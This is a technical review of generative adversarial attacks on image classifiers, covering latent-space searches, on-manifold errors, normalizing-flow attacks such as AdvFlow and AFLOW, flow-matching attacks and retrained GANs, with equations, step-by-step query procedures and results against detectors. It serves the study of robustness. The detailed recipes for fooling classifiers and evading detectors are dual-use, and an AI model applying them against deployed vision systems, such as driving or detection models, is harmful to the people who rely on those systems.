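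The problem remains when software replaces the workers. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) used two automatic checkers and 220 human assessors to compare five programs that generate test images for classifiers. The checkers used networks trained to reconstruct ordinary images from a compressed code, and rejected any image that the networks reconstructed poorly. They accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time, but had trouble with datasets rich in visual detail. They also tested only whether an image belonged to some class in the task, so a 9 that had turned into a clean 4 would pass. Riccio and Tonella found that the programs did not always preserve the original label.

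### Defences against a different attack

The classifiers in these experiments had defences against small pixel changes, but the generated digits lay far outside the range those defences covered. Song and colleagues describe the underlying weakness as covariate shift, meaning that the images a classifier receives in use come from a different distribution than its training images. Standard training does not guarantee how a classifier will perform on such images.

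Dunn and colleagues tested what happens when the defence does cover the attack. They trained an MNIST classifier for 300 steps, each on a batch of 64 images made by the latent search, and the search soon stopped working. Its generator never changes, so few errors remain once the classifier learns to label that generator's images correctly. Their own attack, which retrains the generator against the target, still fooled the classifier after 30 rounds of the same kind of defence. In each round, they added 80,000 attack images to the classifier's training data and then let the generator adapt again from its original state. However, they measured the attack's success rates without human labels.

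The latent search clearly succeeded partly because the target classifier had not trained on generated digits. That can't be the only reason, because other classifiers had not trained on them either and still labelled most of the attack images correctly. The search seems to require both unfamiliar images and access to the target classifier's particular mistakes.

None of this is specific to small datasets. Training an ImageNet classifier against small pixel changes doesn't expose it to generated dogs, just as training an MNIST classifier that way doesn't expose it to generated digits. The attack is associated with small datasets mostly because in 2018 the certified defences worked only on them.

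### Errors among natural-looking images

A generated digit might fool a classifier because of faint artefacts that the generator leaves in every image. The attack would then reveal little about how classifiers handle real handwriting. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) distinguished this possibility from a failure on realistic digits by asking whether adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, the set of images that could occur naturally in a dataset. This set forms a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel combinations.

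Stutz and colleagues built a dataset called FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with each letter shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random by a program. Norm-bounded adversarial examples left this manifold almost at right angles. The natural image closest to each adversarial example was nearly always the original test image.

They then searched for errors on the manifold itself. An on-manifold adversarial example is an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that the classifier gets wrong although its original class *y* is still the most probable one under the true distribution of the data:

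$$f(\tilde{x}) \ne y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \text{ for every other class } y'$$

These probabilities take the place of the human oracle. For FONTS, the attack varied the settings of the program that draws the letters. For handwritten characters, clothing and CelebA faces, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, together with an encoder that maps an image to its code *z*. The attack adds a change ζ to that code and solves

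$$\max_{\zeta} \; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3$$

where dec is the generator and *L* is the classifier's loss, which is high when it gives the right class low confidence. Unlike the latent search for digits, this attack starts from a real image and strictly limits how far the code can move.

The attack found real classifier errors. On FONTS, generator artefacts can't be the cause, because no learned generator is involved and the adversarial images are the same letters in another position. Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, and those with lower test error were harder to fool on the manifold. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors found by a search.

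On-manifold examples were "significantly harder to obtain" than norm-bounded ones, which fits their explanation of why norm-bounded examples leave the manifold. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero on all the natural images around a given one, so moving along the manifold hardly changes the loss, and the gradient has to point away from the manifold. This is a problem for the linear argument, because the latent weights $w_g$ measure how fast the score changes along the generator's surface. If the score is as flat there as the loss, these weights are small and a mean of 0.5 is too high. But on-manifold examples may have been harder to obtain for a simpler reason. The latent codes had only ten dimensions, so even with a mean weight of 0.5, the score changes by just 0.3 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.5.

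The evidence weakens as the images become more varied. On CelebA, reduced to 56 × 48 pixels, the link with test error remained, but most of the adversarial faces did not look very realistic because the generators approximated the manifold poorly. Stutz and colleagues also relied on the class-specific generators to preserve the label and did not ask people to check that it was preserved.

Pope and colleagues later reused FONTS, starting with untransformed letters and allowing up to four kinds of transformation. The intrinsic dimension, estimated with five neighbours, rose from 3.2 to 9.4, and classifiers broadly needed more training images as it rose. If on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, a classifier should make more of them on a more varied dataset, given the same amount of training data.

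### Fooling the classifier or keeping the class

It would follow that MNIST is hard to attack, and Dunn and colleagues say that it is. They suggest that defences may work best on MNIST because it is so simple, and note that the best MNIST classifiers of the time had a test error of around 0.2%. ImageNet classifiers make far more mistakes. In 2021, Pope and colleagues listed best accuracies of 99.84% for MNIST and 88.55% for ImageNet, though wrong labels account for part of that gap.

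This view is compatible with the high validity on digits, because failed searches are not counted in that figure. The search is harder against a more robust classifier, and some of that difficulty appears as lower validity. When Dunn and colleagues attacked an undefended MNIST classifier, people saw the intended digit in 90% of the images, compared with 80% for a certified one. Their generators produced no usable images of 0s meant to be classified as 1s in the time allowed.

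Even on MNIST, fooling the classifier was easier than keeping the images realistic. Dunn and colleagues trained their generator on two losses, one for realism and one for fooling the target, and measured the angle between their gradients. When the generator was trained from scratch, the gradients became nearly opposite, so a step that improved one loss worsened the other. Without countermeasures, the fooling loss dominated, and the share of misclassified images quickly approached 100% while the images became visibly unrealistic and their true class may have changed. Starting from an already trained generator and using the fooling loss on only some training steps each reduced the conflict.

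*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing datasets directly. The researchers ran one search method with three kinds of generator on five tasks, from MNIST to ImageNet, and had 364 people assess the images. The search keeps a population of latent codes and scores each by the gap between the classifier's confidence in the intended class and in the next most likely one. It then mixes and randomly alters the codes with the smallest gaps until one produces an image that the classifier gets wrong. Simple generators did well on MNIST and SVHN, including variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. Diffusion models did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with up to 80% more images that fooled the classifier and still showed the intended class.

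That count combines the two requirements, so we can't tell from it which one the simpler generators failed. The starting points also differed, because the autoencoders began from real test images and the other generators from random codes. But no increase in the target classifiers' accuracy on the harder tasks explains the pattern, and the generators that draw complex images best had the advantage. Both facts suggest that validity is the harder requirement at scale. So does Dunn and colleagues' attempt on ImageNet, which fooled the classifier within a few dozen training steps while image quality fell.

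## Attacks with normalizing flows and the problem of resolution

Keeping the class may be the harder requirement on varied photographs, but an attacker can make it easier by starting from a photograph whose class is known and searching only among codes close to that photograph's code. With a GAN, finding that code takes an extra network, like the inverter that Zhao and colleagues trained, and the code usually reproduces the photograph only roughly. A normalizing flow gives the exact code of any image, but the code has to be as long as the image, so modeling large photographs takes a lot of computation.

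### Why the code is as long as the image

Let *g* be the function that turns a code *z* into an image *x*, and *g*⁻¹ its inverse. The numbers in a code usually come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The change-of-variables formula then gives the probability density of any image:

$$p(x) = p(z)\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right|^{-1}$$

The matrix ∂*g*/∂*z*, called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each pixel value changes with each number in the code. Its determinant measures how much *g* stretches space near *z*. If *g* doubles a single number, for example, it spreads the same codes over twice the range, so the density halves.

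The code and the image must have the same number of entries because only a square matrix has a determinant. Invertibility also requires this. A smooth generator with 128 latent numbers can reach at most a 128-dimensional surface within the space of all pixel combinations, so almost every photograph lies off that surface and has no code. If the code were longer than the image, many codes would produce the same picture, so the generator would have no inverse.

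Training adjusts the flow to maximize the average log-density of the training images. This requires computing the determinant at every step, but doesn't require a second network to evaluate the images. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows*, note that the computation needed for a determinant grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, so its determinant would take 49³, or about 118,000, times as much computation.

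Flow designers avoid this cost with coupling layers, which have simple determinants. Each layer splits its input into two halves and uses each half to rescale and shift the other. Dolatabadi and colleagues used a modified form of a flow called Real NVP, in which a layer computes

$$x_1 = z_1 \odot \exp(s_1(z_2)) + t_1(z_2)$$

$$x_2 = z_2 \odot \exp(s_2(x_1)) + t_2(x_1)$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The functions *s* and *t* are ordinary neural networks and need no inverse of their own. To run the layer backwards, the program puts *x₁* into *s₂* and *t₂* and solves the second equation, which gives $z_2 = (x_2 - t_2(x_1)) \odot \exp(-s_2(x_1))$. It then uses *z₂* to recover *z₁* from the first equation. The determinant is the exponential of the sum of all the entries of *s₁* and *s₂*.

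Each layer makes only a simple change, so a flow needs many layers, with shuffles between them to change which numbers are in each half. A flow also keeps the full count of numbers at every stage, whereas a GAN can start from 128 and expand them gradually. Dolatabadi and colleagues reduced the computation by sending three quarters of the numbers straight to the code partway through and passing only the other quarter through the last six layers.

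### How AdvFlow searches

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, attacked classifiers that reveal only their confidence in each label. To their knowledge, no earlier attack had used a normalizing flow. If *y* is the photograph's correct class and *f(c | x′)* is the classifier's confidence that image *x′* belongs to class *c*, the attack tries to lower the loss

$$L(x') = \max\{0,\ \log f(y \mid x') - \max_{c \ne y} \log f(c \mid x')\}$$

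With 80% confidence in "cat" and 10% in "dog", the loss for a picture of a cat is log 8, or about 2.1. It reaches zero when some wrong class draws level with the right one. The search then runs as follows:

1. The attacker computes the code of the clean image, *z*_clean = *g*⁻¹(*x*), and picks a small random shift μ.
2. The program draws 20 shifts around μ, each of the form μ + σε_k, where σ is 0.1 and ε_k is random noise from the standard normal distribution.
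3. The flow turns each shifted code into an image. The program projects the image by clipping every pixel value to within 8/255 of the original.
4. The attacker queries the classifier with the 20 images, computes their losses, and rescales the losses to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
5. The program estimates the gradient as $\frac{1}{20\sigma}\sum_k \hat{L}_k \epsilon_k$, where $\hat{L}_k$ is the rescaled loss of image *k*.
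6. It moves μ by 0.02 times this estimate, in the direction that lowers the loss, and returns to step 2.

After at most 500 rounds, or 10,000 queries, the attack outputs the projected image for the code *z*_clean + μ.

The estimate works because shifts with below-average losses have a negative $\hat{L}_k$, so subtracting the sum moves μ towards them. The attack is minimising the average loss *J*(μ) over the whole cloud of codes around μ. Since the gradient of the log of a normal density with respect to its mean is ε/σ, that average has the gradient

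$$\nabla_\mu J = \mathbb{E}\left[L \cdot \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right]$$

This formula contains the classifier's outputs but not its weights. The technique is called natural evolution strategies (NES). The density *p(x)* is used only to train the flow, not in the search. The attack then uses the flow as a two-way map.

The attack in the workshop paper, which Dolatabadi and colleagues later called Greedy AdvFlow, has a simpler update. It averages the four shifts with the lowest losses, makes that average the new μ, and stops as soon as one image fools the classifier. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that its success rate was about the same as AdvFlow's on CIFAR-10 and one to two percentage points higher on SVHN.

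### Why the changes follow the image

The natural comparison is with NATTACK, an earlier attack that runs the same kind of search without a flow. In place of *g* it applies a fixed function, ½(tanh *z* + 1), to each pixel value separately. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a lemma about how the two attacks differ. For a small latent shift δ_z, the change in the image is

$$\delta = g(g^{-1}(x) + \delta_z) - x \approx \left(\nabla g^{-1}(x)\right)^{-1} \delta_z$$

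The matrix on the right, *B*, is the flow's Jacobian at the clean image's code. If the entries of δ_z vary independently with standard deviation σ, the pixel changes have covariance σ²*BBᵀ*. For NATTACK, *B* is diagonal, so the random change to one pixel is unrelated to the change to its neighbours. In a useful flow, *B* has nonzero entries off the diagonal, so pixels change together.

Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that AdvFlow's changes take on the structure of the image, and in their magnified examples the changes do trace the outlines of objects. But the lemma shows only that the changes depend on each other. A flow with random weights also mixes pixels, but Dolatabadi and colleagues report that its changes look like random noise. The resemblance to the image must therefore come from training, which teaches the flow to place similar pictures at nearby codes. The lemma also leaves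 out the clipping in step 3.

### What the projection does

The 8/255 projection makes AdvFlow a norm-bounded attack, not an unrestricted one. Dolatabadi and colleagues say this limit distinguishes their attack from Song and colleagues'. The limit lets them reuse the photograph's label, and they report success rates without a human check of validity.

Without the projection, the search would be limited only by how far the code could move. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) uses such a search to make altered CIFAR-10 images for training classifiers. Like Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold attack, the search looks for the latent shift, within a fixed limit, that most increases the classifier's loss, but it uses a flow instead of an encoder and generator.

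The resulting changes depended on the content of the picture. They can exceed 8/255 per pixel value, but people would then need to check that the images still belong to their original class. The paper treats the attack as a search among natural images, which is accurate only while the latent codes stay typical. A flow assigns a code to every array of pixels, including television static, so a search that goes far enough can end in an image with no recognizable content. A GAN is less prone to this because it can produce only a limited set of images.

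### Results on small images

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed AdvFlow to evade detectors, which screen images before they reach the classifier, and tested it against three of them. The Mahalanobis detector models the classifier's internal features for each class as a normal distribution and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest class. Res-Flow replaces the normal distribution with a normalizing flow. LID estimates the intrinsic dimension around an image, on the theory that it is higher for adversarial images.

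The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the probability (in percent) that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50.

| Dataset and detector | NATTACK | AdvFlow, untrained flow | AdvFlow, trained flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LID | 78.69 | 84.39 | 57.59 |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 97.95 | 99.50 | 66.85 |
| CIFAR-10, Res-Flow | 97.90 | 99.40 | 67.03 |
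| SVHN, LID | 57.70 | 58.92 | 61.11 |
| SVHN, Mahalanobis | 73.17 | 74.67 | 64.72 |
| SVHN, Res-Flow | 69.70 | 74.86 | 64.68 |

On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector detected NATTACK almost perfectly but did only modestly better than guessing against AdvFlow. The detectors had trained on examples of the attack they faced, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the drop. The comparison with the untrained flow is the best evidence that learning from images hides the attack, because the two versions are otherwise the same. The benefit is much smaller on SVHN, where LID detected AdvFlow slightly better than NATTACK.

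Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, NATTACK succeeded on every image, and AdvFlow succeeded on 99.42% with about four times as many queries. Against three adversarially trained classifiers, AdvFlow succeeded 40% to 41% of the time with about half as many queries as NATTACK, which succeeded 37% to 39% of the time. PGD with full access to the same classifiers reached only 46% to 48%, so AdvFlow and NATTACK had little room to improve.

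Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that AdvFlow does relatively well against defended classifiers because it alters larger features, while NATTACK works at the level of single pixels. Their transfer tests fit this explanation. AdvFlow images made against one defended classifier fooled other defended classifiers more easily than they fooled an ordinary one.

The attacker doesn't need the classifier's training data. A flow trained on 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images worked about as well as one trained on the classifier's own 50,000 training images. With a flow trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar pictures with different classes, the attack's success rate on defended classifiers fell by less than two percentage points.

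### The low-resolution workaround

Dolatabadi and colleagues describe high-resolution flows as computationally demanding, especially for images as varied as ImageNet's. They instead trained a flow on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64, with the same design and training settings as for the small datasets. To attack a full-size photograph *x*, the program shrinks it to *x*_low, finds the code of the small version and draws shifted codes *z_k* as before. It then isolates the change that each shift makes:

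$$\gamma_k = g(z_k) - x_{\text{low}}$$

The program enlarges γ_k by bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of its nearest neighbours in the small version. It adds this blurred enlargement to the sharp full-size photograph, clips the change to the 8/255 limit and queries the classifier with the result.

This limits the changes the attack can make. Bilinear interpolation is a linear operation, so the enlarged change is *U*γ, where *U* is a fixed matrix. For a 224 × 224 colour image, *U* has 150,528 rows but only 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 columns, so its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 12,288 dimensions, or 8.2% of the total. Clipping can move the final change outside this subspace, but the change still depends on only 12,288 numbers. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that usually takes 299 × 299 images, the subspace has at most 4.6% of the total dimensions.

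Each pixel of the low-resolution change covers a block about 3.5 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 photograph. The attack can darken one side of a dog's face, for example, but it can't alter single hairs.

This restriction doesn't necessarily make the classifier harder to fool. With fewer dimensions to explore, 20 samples per round give a better estimate of the gradient. Smooth changes also tend to be effective. SimBA, another black-box attack, builds its changes from wave patterns because earlier work found that smooth random noise is more likely to fool a classifier.

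### What the learned image prior added on ImageNet

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the workaround on 1,000 ImageNet images with at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the success rates in percent, again without human checks. The comparison includes Bandits, an attack that exploits similarities between gradients at nearby pixels and successive steps.

| Target classifier | Bandits | SimBA | NATTACK | AdvFlow, trained flow | AdvFlow, untrained flow |
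|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 87.80 | 80.95 | 95.06 | 87.50 | 97.78 |
| VGG-16 | 95.46 | 97.95 | 99.57 | 97.51 | 99.35 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.79 | 98.42 | 99.47 | 95.58 | 98.42 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 50.77 | 47.55 | 33.99 | 57.20 | Not reported |

The learned image prior (what the flow picked up in training about how pictures look) weakened the attack on all three undefended classifiers, where the trained flow did worse than the same flow with random weights. On Inception-v3, the trained flow did worse by ten points and needed a median of 800 queries, compared with 200 for the random one. Dolatabadi and colleagues regard the lost performance as a trade-off for changes that resemble the image.

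On the defended ResNet-50, AdvFlow beat NATTACK by 23 points and needed an average of 382 queries, compared with NATTACK's 2,171. The learned prior's contribution to this lead is unclear because Dolatabadi and colleagues did not report results for the untrained flow on this classifier. Bandits and SimBA have no learned image model, but both tend to make smooth changes, and they beat NATTACK by 17 and 14 points, so blurring alone may explain much of AdvFlow's lead. The defence was also relatively weak for this test, since the classifier had been trained against changes of up to 4/255 and the attacks could use 8/255.

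Nobody measured detectability on ImageNet, as Dolatabadi and colleagues ran the three detectors only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For ImageNet they show magnified changes that tend to follow the shapes in the photograph, and they state that the images come from the same distribution as the data. The argument for this claim on small images applies only partly to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the attack image is an output of the flow, apart from clipping, but on ImageNet it is the sum of a photograph and an enlarged change, and the flow has never modelled images of that size. A detector could use the lack of fine detail in the change, but it would first have to separate the change from the photograph.

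The later attack *STBA* (2024) keeps the search but applies it to a flow field, which moves pixels. Other researchers tried to reduce the number of queries, which *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) identifies as AdvFlow's weakness. For example, CGAttack learns a distribution of adversarial changes in advance and uses queries to adjust only part of it.

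*DTA* (2023), a flow-based attack for attackers who can make few queries, uses pairs of clean and adversarial images to learn where the latent codes of adversarial images lie. Drawing codes from the standard normal distribution worked badly. Using the mean and variance of the training images' codes instead raised attack success by 26% to 37% on ImageNet.

### AFLOW and tighter pixel limits

*AFLOW* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also starts from the code of a clean photograph, but adjusts it with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, so the attacker needs access to the target classifier's weights. After each step, the program decodes the image, clips it to within a fixed distance of the original and checks whether it fools the classifier. The clipping makes AFLOW norm-bounded too, with stricter limits of 1, 2 or 4 out of 255.

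Liu and colleagues tested AFLOW on Caltech-256, which has 30,607 photographs in 257 classes, and Places365, which contains scenes. Both are closer to ImageNet in variety than datasets of digits or faces are. They also used a subset of ImageNet from a 2017 attack contest. On that subset, with a perturbation limit of 1/255, AFLOW fooled four undefended classifiers 87% to 97% of the time, compared with 26% to 53% for PGD and 18% to 41% for AdvFlow.

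The gap is hard to attribute to the flow. Every image AFLOW produces lies within the same pixel limit as PGD's, so a thorough pixel search could find it too. Liu and colleagues ran PGD and its relatives with a software toolkit's default settings, which may be poorly suited to such a small limit. The comparison with AdvFlow is also uneven, because AdvFlow doesn't use gradients. AFLOW's advantage mostly disappeared against four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Its success rate ranged from 10% to 55% depending on the limit, and it was the best attack in six of twelve comparisons.

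AFLOW does provide some evidence about appearance on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues compared the attack images with the originals using LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's features and adjusted to match human judgements. AFLOW scored 0.010, compared with 0.023 for AdvFlow and 0.149 for BIM, a close relative of PGD. By PSNR, which measures pixel error, AFLOW and BIM were almost equal at 36.8 and 36.7 decibels. AFLOW's changes were therefore about as large as BIM's but less noticeable by LPIPS. A limit of 1/255 would give a PSNR of at least 48 decibels, so these scores must come from a looser limit.

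The detector tests, like AdvFlow's, covered only CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where AUROC ranged from 52 to 65. Liu and colleagues don't state the flow's architecture or the resolution it worked at, so it is unclear how they handled large images.

### Normalizing flows since 2025

Flows fell out of favour around 2021 and 2022 as diffusion models improved, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). Interest returned in 2025 with TarFlow, from a team at Apple. TarFlow cuts an image into patches and transforms each one using a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. As *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) sets out, a layer computes

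$$z'_j = \big(z_j - m(z_{<j})\big) \odot \exp\big(-a(z_{<j})\big)$$

where *z_j* is patch *j* and *m* and *a* are amounts that the transformer computes from all the patches before it. This resembles a coupling layer, but each patch depends on everything earlier in the sequence instead of on one fixed half. Successive layers usually reverse the order of the patches. The program can encode a whole image in one pass per layer, but to generate an image it has to work through the patches one at a time.

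TarFlow works on ImageNet at 256 × 256, where its code has 196,608 numbers, 16 times as many as in AdvFlow's ImageNet flow. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (2026) lists an FID of 5.56 for TarFlow with 1.3 billion parameters. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. *MIMFlow* (2026) lists 4.69 for TarFlow, but the first paper gives that figure for a related model, STARFlow. At 128 × 128, iTARFlow, an improved version of TarFlow, reduced FID from 5.03 to 2.44.

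The best-known successor, STARFlow, uses an autoencoder to compress each image and models the compressed version instead of the pixels. It achieves an FID of 2.40 at 256 × 256. *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (2025) compresses each image to 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers, 1/48 of the original size. *SimFlow* (2025) trains the autoencoder and the flow together and reaches 512 × 512. Researchers have also extended flows to video, to models that combine text and images (*STARFlow2*, 2026), and to simulated environments (*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, 2026).

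These models have removed the obstacle that led Dolatabadi and colleagues to work at 64 × 64, but no published attack on image classifiers appears to use TarFlow, STARFlow or their successors. An attack built on STARFlow would search only 4,096 numbers, a third as many as AdvFlow's workaround does, but its changes need not be blurred because the autoencoder's decoder can produce sharp detail. The attacker would lose the exact inverse, because an autoencoder reproduces a photograph only approximately, though AdvFlow's trick of adding only the change to the original photograph would help.

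A better flow may not make a better attack. *The Coupling Within* (2026) reports distances between codes in a TarFlow model of compressed ImageNet images. Two copies of one image with different faint noise were 0.025 apart, but their codes were 0.26 apart. The codes of unrelated images were 1.00 apart. A large part of the code seems to describe noise rather than content. An attacker who moves the code a moderate distance might therefore change little except noise, which a pixel attack can do with far less computation.

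### Attacks with flow matching

A flow-matching model is also invertible in principle, because a program can follow its learned velocities backwards from an image to noise. Attackers have adopted these models sooner than the new normalizing flows, perhaps because several leading image generators use flow matching. *Dual-Flow* (2025) presents a transfer attack that can aim at several target classes without starting afresh for each image. Most of the other flow-matching attacks target systems other than ImageNet classifiers.

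*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attacks the vision network of a driving system. The method compresses a camera image with an autoencoder and runs the flow backwards to noise in one step. It then alters the noise and the velocity, and generates the attack image in one step. The attacker needs the vision network's internal features, so this is a white-box attack.

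*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) extends an image-editing attack to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses rectified flow. The attack estimates the finished image from a half-noisy one in a single step instead of running the generator in full.

Attacks designed for diffusion models don't automatically work with flow matching. When *Adv-TGD* adapted its face attack to FLUX, restricting the changes to the face within the compressed image caused visible artefacts, and the attack had to sample from a range of noise levels instead of using one fixed level. *IDATA* (2026) keeps using diffusion but makes the process invertible. *FlowPure* (2025) uses flow matching for defence and tries to remove adversarial changes before an image reaches the classifier.

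Flow matching doesn't solve the labelling problem either. The generator in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration* only slightly alters existing digits, but a few of its images look like a different number, such as a 1 that now looks like a 7.

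## Attacks with large GANs

The latent search can only find mistakes among images that its generator already produces, so a classifier trained on those images soon resists it. Dunn and colleagues' attack instead changes the generator's weights, training it to produce images that one particular classifier gets wrong.

### Training the generator to fool a classifier

A GAN's generator normally trains on a realism loss, which falls as the discriminator rates its images as more realistic. Dunn and colleagues added a fooling loss. If $f_c(x)$ is the target classifier's score for class *c*, and *y* is the class that the attacker requests from the generator, the untargeted version is

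$$l_{\text{fool}} = f_y(x) - \max_{c \ne y} f_c(x)$$

The loss is positive while the requested class has the highest score and negative once another class scores higher. A targeted attack uses a similar loss, which turns negative when the target class has the highest score. As in the latent search, the generator could lower the loss by drawing the wrong digit. The discriminator discourages this because it also receives the requested label and learns what real images of that digit look like.

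The target classifier's weights stay fixed while the generator and discriminator continue training. After this training, each attack image takes one pass through the generator, while Song and colleagues' attack takes 100 to 500 search steps. However, the attacker has to retrain the generator for every new target classifier and, in a targeted attack, for every target label.

### The conflict between realism and fooling

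To measure the conflict between the two losses, Dunn and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between their gradients at each training step:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\nabla l_{\text{real}} \cdot \nabla l_{\text{fool}}}{\|\nabla l_{\text{real}}\| \, \|\nabla l_{\text{fool}}\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the two gradients point the same way, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. According to Dunn and colleagues, two random gradients would rarely give a value above 0.001 or below −0.001. When they trained a generator from random weights, the cosine moved towards −1. Opposite gradients of equal length cancel out, so the generator learns nothing. If one is longer, training improves its loss and worsens the other, which is how the fooling loss came to dominate.

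One of the three remedies was realistic pretraining, which means training the generator on the realism loss alone before introducing the fooling loss. Since adversarial images seem to exist near almost every possible image, it makes sense to start among realistic images and look for adversarial ones nearby. With a pretrained generator, the gradients of the two losses conflicted much less.

The next remedy changes how the losses combine. If the program simply adds them, it keeps rewarding the generator for making a misclassified image even more strongly misclassified. Dunn and colleagues multiplied them instead, after passing each through a function *s*:

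$$l = s(l_{\text{real}}) \cdot s(l_{\text{fool}}), \qquad s(u) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{u} & \text{if } u \le 0 \\ 2 + u & \text{if } u > 0 \end{cases}$$

(The paper includes a constant for demanding extra confidence, which they set to zero.) By the product rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla l = s(l_{\text{fool}})\, s'(l_{\text{real}})\, \nabla l_{\text{real}} + s(l_{\text{real}})\, s'(l_{\text{fool}})\, \nabla l_{\text{fool}}$$

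When the requested class leads by 3 points, the fooling loss is 3, the slope *s′* is 1, and the fooling gradient has full weight. When that class trails by 3 points, the slope is *e*⁻³, or about 0.05, so the gradient has about a twentieth of that weight. Zero is a natural cut-off for the fooling loss because the classifier's answer changes there. Zero is a more arbitrary cut-off for the realism loss used on MNIST, since adding a constant to all of the discriminator's realism scores would not affect its training.

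The last remedy is to choose the loss at random at each step. The program uses the combined loss with probability μ and the realism loss alone otherwise. Raising μ produces more misclassified images but makes the images less realistic. Dunn and colleagues call μ the attack rate and usually set it to 0.1, so about 4,500 of the 45,000 steps in one MNIST run would have used the combined loss.

On MNIST, the remedies kept most of the generator's realism. Workers had to pick out the one generated digit among ten images, a test in which perfectly realistic images would escape detection 90% of the time. Images from the retrained generator escaped 50% of the time, compared with 53% for images from the original generator that happened to fool the same classifier. Validity rose from 66% to 80%, probably because an ordinary generator produces few images that fool a good classifier, and a large share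 of those are digits it drew wrongly.

How often the images transferred to another classifier depended heavily on which classifier received them. Across six MNIST classifiers, between 1.3% and 67.8% of the images made against one also fooled another, and every rate of 48% or more involved the same receiving classifier. These rates were measured without a human check.

### BigGAN on ImageNet

Dunn and colleagues then applied the method to BigGAN, the leading ImageNet generator at the time, and attacked a ResNet-152 classifier. In the untargeted attack, over 99% of the images fooled the classifier within 40 gradient steps, compared with the roughly 100,000 steps needed to train BigGAN from scratch.

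An untargeted attack on ImageNet can easily succeed, because any of the 999 wrong labels counts, including a closely related breed of dog. An image too distorted to recognise would also count. Targeted attacks are a stricter test, and they typically took about 100 steps before more than 10% of the images received the chosen label, such as "tabby cat" or "slug". At the attack rate of 0.1 used in these runs, only about ten of those steps would have included the fooling loss.

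The cost was image quality. BigGAN's Inception Score typically fell from 70 to 12. This score, which Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses an ImageNet classifier called Inception to rate a large set of generated images:

$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y)\big)\Big)$$

Here *p(y | x)* is the probability Inception assigns to each label for image *x*, and *p(y)* is the average of those probabilities over the whole set. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. The score is high when Inception assigns a high probability to one label for each image and the images cover many classes. If that probability were always 1 and the labels were spread evenly over *k* classes, the score would be *k*. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the score can range from 1 to 1,000.

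By this measure, the attack reduced BigGAN to the standard of mid-2017, when the best score was about 12. The score may have fallen because the images became harder to recognise or less varied, or because they fooled Inception as well as ResNet-152, since both learned the same classes. But if Inception gave the target label to 10% of the images and its results for the rest didn't change, a score of 70 would fall only to about 63, assuming full confidence and an even spread across classes. Nearly 60% of the images would need the same label for the score to fall to 12, so less recognisable images are the likelier explanation.

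The score can't measure validity, because its formula doesn't include the requested class. A generator that produced a clear picture of a cat for every dog requested could score well. Dunn and colleagues collected human labels only for MNIST, so the 99% and 10% are shares of images that fooled the classifier. Nobody knows how many of those images still showed the requested class. They speculated that longer training would restore some of the lost realism.

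### Changing activations instead of weights

A year later the same group went back to a fixed generator and had people check the ImageNet results. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, used a version of BigGAN that produces 512 × 512 images and altered the numbers passing between its layers. If $g_i$ is layer *i* and *a* is its input, the altered layer computes

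$$g'_i(a) = g_i(a) + \sigma_i \odot p_i$$

where *p_i* is the change that the attack looks for and σ_i is the usual spread of each number at that layer. Changes to early layers affect large features, such as the shape of a building, and changes to late layers affect textures and edges. In one example, the attack made the classifier label a volcano "goldfish" by darkening the sky, adding lava and altering the texture of the trees.

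The search uses gradients to raise the score of a randomly chosen wrong label. It starts with a tight limit on the total size of the changes and loosens it a little after each step, so it tends to stop at a fairly small change. A typical search took about 100 steps, or roughly a minute on one GPU.

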